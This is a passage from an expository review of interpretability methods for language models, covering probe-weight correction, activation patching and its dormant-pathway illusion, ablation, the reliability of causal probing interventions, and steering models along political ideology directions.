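The decoder's output has a variance of 1, so the last factor changes nothing, and the formula recovers the signal direction. Two later studies, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, apply this correction before mapping their decoders' weights onto brain areas.

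In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in their average on the first coordinate, but the best classifier gives the second coordinate twice as much weight. This weight cancels correlated noise and raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92. Applying the formula to this classifier recovers the difference between the class means. This supports Marks and Tegmark's preference for the difference of means for interventions.

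The corrected direction still reflects only a correlation. In activations for cities, the direction that correlates with latitude would also include climate and anything else that changes from north to south. The formula also uses no information about later layers, so finding out which direction they respond to requires an intervention.

### Patching, ablation and steering

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with two landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activation of one component, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries information that determines the answer. The inserted activation comes from a real input, so the component stays within its normal range. But the two prompts differ in more than location,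 and patching a whole component cannot show which difference changed the output. Patching a single direction is more specific, but it combines parts of two activations into a vector that perhaps no input would produce.

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component or direction, but performance may also fall because the ablation damages the model more generally. For example, if a coordinate always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero takes it far outside its normal range, so later layers may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Setting it to its average of 10 avoids this.

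If removing a concept doesn't hurt performance, the model may have other ways to get the same information. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others in which normally inactive components compensated when the researchers removed another component. Similarly, when Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Their method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers could rebuild the property from what remained. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept, unless the researchers also check that the information stays absent afterwards.

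Steering shows that the model's output responds to a direction. For example, fixing a time neuron's value changed the decade that Llama-2 predicted. Steering is the easiest intervention to apply to free text because it needs no matched pair of prompts. But the researcher chooses how much to change the activations, and a large enough change can produce effects that never occur in ordinary use.

All three interventions need a comparison with random directions. The sentiment direction of Tigges and colleagues passed this control, but it is easy to pass because activations vary little along most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. A stricter control would use a direction for an unrelated concept along which activations vary just as much, such as a probe for the politicians' ages in the case of ideology.

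### Dormant pathways

Patching along a direction can change the output exactly as expected even when the model doesn't use that direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also equals $x$ but is not connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

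Suppose we run the network on the inputs 3 and 5, which give hidden vectors of (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5), and patch from the second run into the first along (1, 1, 0). The vectors differ by 2 on the first unit and do not differ on the second. Patching spreads this difference over both units, so it adds (1, 1, 0) and gives (4, 1, 3). The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The patch used the difference on the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit, but a researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0).

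The same thing happens in GPT-2. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". It relies partly on a signal about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block and in the residual stream. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by optimising its effect on the output. Earlier research had found that this MLP block contributes very little to the task.

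In the table, 0% means patching had no effect on the model's preference for the correct name, and 100% means the preference disappeared. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
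| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but replacing one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. These results are hard to reconcile if the model normally uses that direction. The MLP has 3,072 neurons, but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. A similar test on the direction in the residual stream reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

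Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another interpretation, in which the MLP contains two copies of the signal that normally cancel out and patching changes only one of them. They find this implausible because the same would have to be true of almost every MLP block between two communicating components.

Directions found by optimising their effect on the output are most prone to the illusion, because the optimisation can exploit any route to the output. A probe is less likely to include a dormant part, because researchers fit it without regard to the output. It can still include a disconnected part, which would weaken steering along it. In the sentiment experiments, researchers patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

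### How precisely interventions change a concept

An intervention on ideology that also changed the tone of the text would be hard to interpret. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured such side effects in BERT. BERT had to fill in the missing verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", choosing "locks" to agree with "boy" and not "lock" to agree with "keys". The researchers tried to change whether BERT's activation represented the subject as singular or plural without changing what it represented about the other noun.

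They judged the result with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. Completeness is 1 if the probe for the subject is certain of the new value or, when the aim is to remove the information, if it gives singular and plural equal probability. Selectivity is 1 if the output of the probe for the other noun stays the same. (This is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang, which concerns random tags.) Reliability combines completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$ in a harmonic mean:

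$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but near-zero completeness, so its reliability is also near zero. The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, changes the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, changes the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
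| AutoAttack | nonlinear, changes the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear, changes the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Even AlterRep, the best method, moved the other noun's probe by an average of 28% of the largest possible amount. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, the method behind amnesic probing, but it pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of deleting a component. The classifiers' directions were therefore good enough to change the value but not to remove it.

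Canby and colleagues suggest that removing a property can produce an activation that corresponds to no real input. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives the sentence a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject with no grammatical number. A validation probe trained only on real activations may therefore respond arbitrarily to an activation without number, so the low completeness scores may partly reflect a failure of the probes. By the same reasoning, removal should make more sense for sentiment, since a text can be neutral in tone, than for latitude, which every city has.

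No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. This could mean that BERT represents number less linearly in its earlier layers, but the evidence comes from one model and one grammatical task.

More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. At most settings, AlterRep in the last layer reduced accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero, so BERT almost always chose the wrong form. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its method achieved perfect completeness and had the highest reliability on all but one of the main test sets. These scores can detect side effects only on properties that have a validation probe.

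### Ideology directions in other tasks

If a model uses its ideology direction as a general representation of politics, steering along that direction should affect more than the essays it writes. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, trained the same kind of probe as Kim and colleagues on lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores, then steered three models while they detected bias, predicted votes and rewrote partisan text.

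For the bias task, GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 statements in the names of 40 lawmakers on six issues, including abortion and military aid to Ukraine. The models labeled each statement as leaning liberal or conservative. Zhang steered 8 to 96 attention heads at seven strengths, from −30 (left) to 30 (right). The table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average label.

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
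|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Zhang takes a negative correlation to mean that a model steered to the right called more statements liberal. The scoring Zhang describes, with +2 for liberal and −2 for conservative, would give the opposite sign, but the labels from Llama-2 fit this reading. Zhang compares the pattern to a change in point of view, since the same text looks further left to someone on the right. Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite. Zhang suggests that it treats its own position and the text's as the same, but this does not explain why the sign changed at 32 heads and changed back at 64.

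These correlations measure how consistently the label changes with steering strength, not how much it changes. Each is based on only seven averages and would equal 1 even if the label moved by 0.01 at every step. When steering is weak enough, almost any direction changes a model's output roughly in proportion to the strength, so a random direction could also produce a correlation near 1 or −1. Zhang's main experiments don't include random directions. The size of the change in Llama-2 with 32 heads steered is better evidence. At a strength of −30, the model labelled most of the statements conservative, and at 30 it labelled the great majority liberal.

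The models' answers about voting were much harder to steer. Zhang asked the models whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, using 40 versions of the question and steering strengths of up to 20, because a strength of 30 often produced incoherent answers. All three models almost always answered that the liberal would vote for Biden, however they were steered. For the conservative, steering to the right increased votes for Trump in Llama-3.1, increased votes for Biden in Llama-2, and made little difference in Qwen.

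Zhang concludes that vote choice depends partly on other representations, or that training models to give acceptable answers has made them harder to steer. In a longer thesis with the same title, Zhang (2026) adds that the word "liberal" or "conservative" in the prompt may fix the model's position so firmly that steering cannot override it. This is the simplest explanation for the liberal voter result, because the prompt nearly states the answer. It doesn't explain why steering moved Llama-2's conservative voter in the wrong direction.

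In the third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally. According to GPT-5's labels, steering shifted the rewrites in the expected direction on both sides. One rewrite steered to the left introduced the phrase "systemic oppression". Steering to the right often made the text less coherent.

The thesis also steers an image generator, Janus-Pro, along an ideology direction derived from text. At a strength of 100, steering left put Hillary Clinton in a high-collared Zhongshan suit, and steering right put her in a black leather jacket. The direction's influence thus extends to clothing, which has little to do with how members of Congress vote. Zhang accepts that the direction probably mixes ideology with party affiliation and recognition of particular politicians.

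Gurgurov and colleagues got more consistent results with questionnaire answers, possibly in part because they steered along a difference of means, which follows the variation in the activations, rather than a probe's weights. It may also have helped that agreeing with a political statement is closer to the texts they used to compute the direction than predicting someone's vote is.

### What successful steering settles

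Many researchers treat successful steering as the causal evidence that a probe can't provide. The argument has some force because they fit the probe to labels, not to the model's output. They therefore have no reason to expect steering to change the output as predicted unless later layers respond to something along the probe's direction. If steering in opposite directions has opposite effects and steering in random directions has little effect, the result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

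Others object that steering shows only that a direction can influence the output. This is true of steering on its own, because steering can move activations much further along the direction than ordinary prompts do. Suppose adding 6 units along an ideology direction raises the log-odds of a conservative answer by 3, or 0.5 per unit, but real liberal and conservative prompts differ by only 0.4 units along the direction, while the log-odds of their answers differ by 2. If the effect is proportional, the direction accounts for only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of that difference, or a tenth, even though steering along it has a large effect.

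Patching measures this share more directly because it moves the score only as far as two real inputs differ. The patching results for sentiment are therefore better evidence of use than any steered text. The evidence is stronger when ablating the direction worsens performance on the same task and when researchers can identify the components that read the direction, as Tigges and colleagues did for part of the sentiment circuit.

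In the work on ideology, Kim and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues, and Zhang all relied on steering. When Tam removed a party direction, some of the slant remained. A more informative experiment would take prompts about a Democrat and a Republican, swap only their scores along the direction, and measure how much of the difference between the model's two statements disappears.
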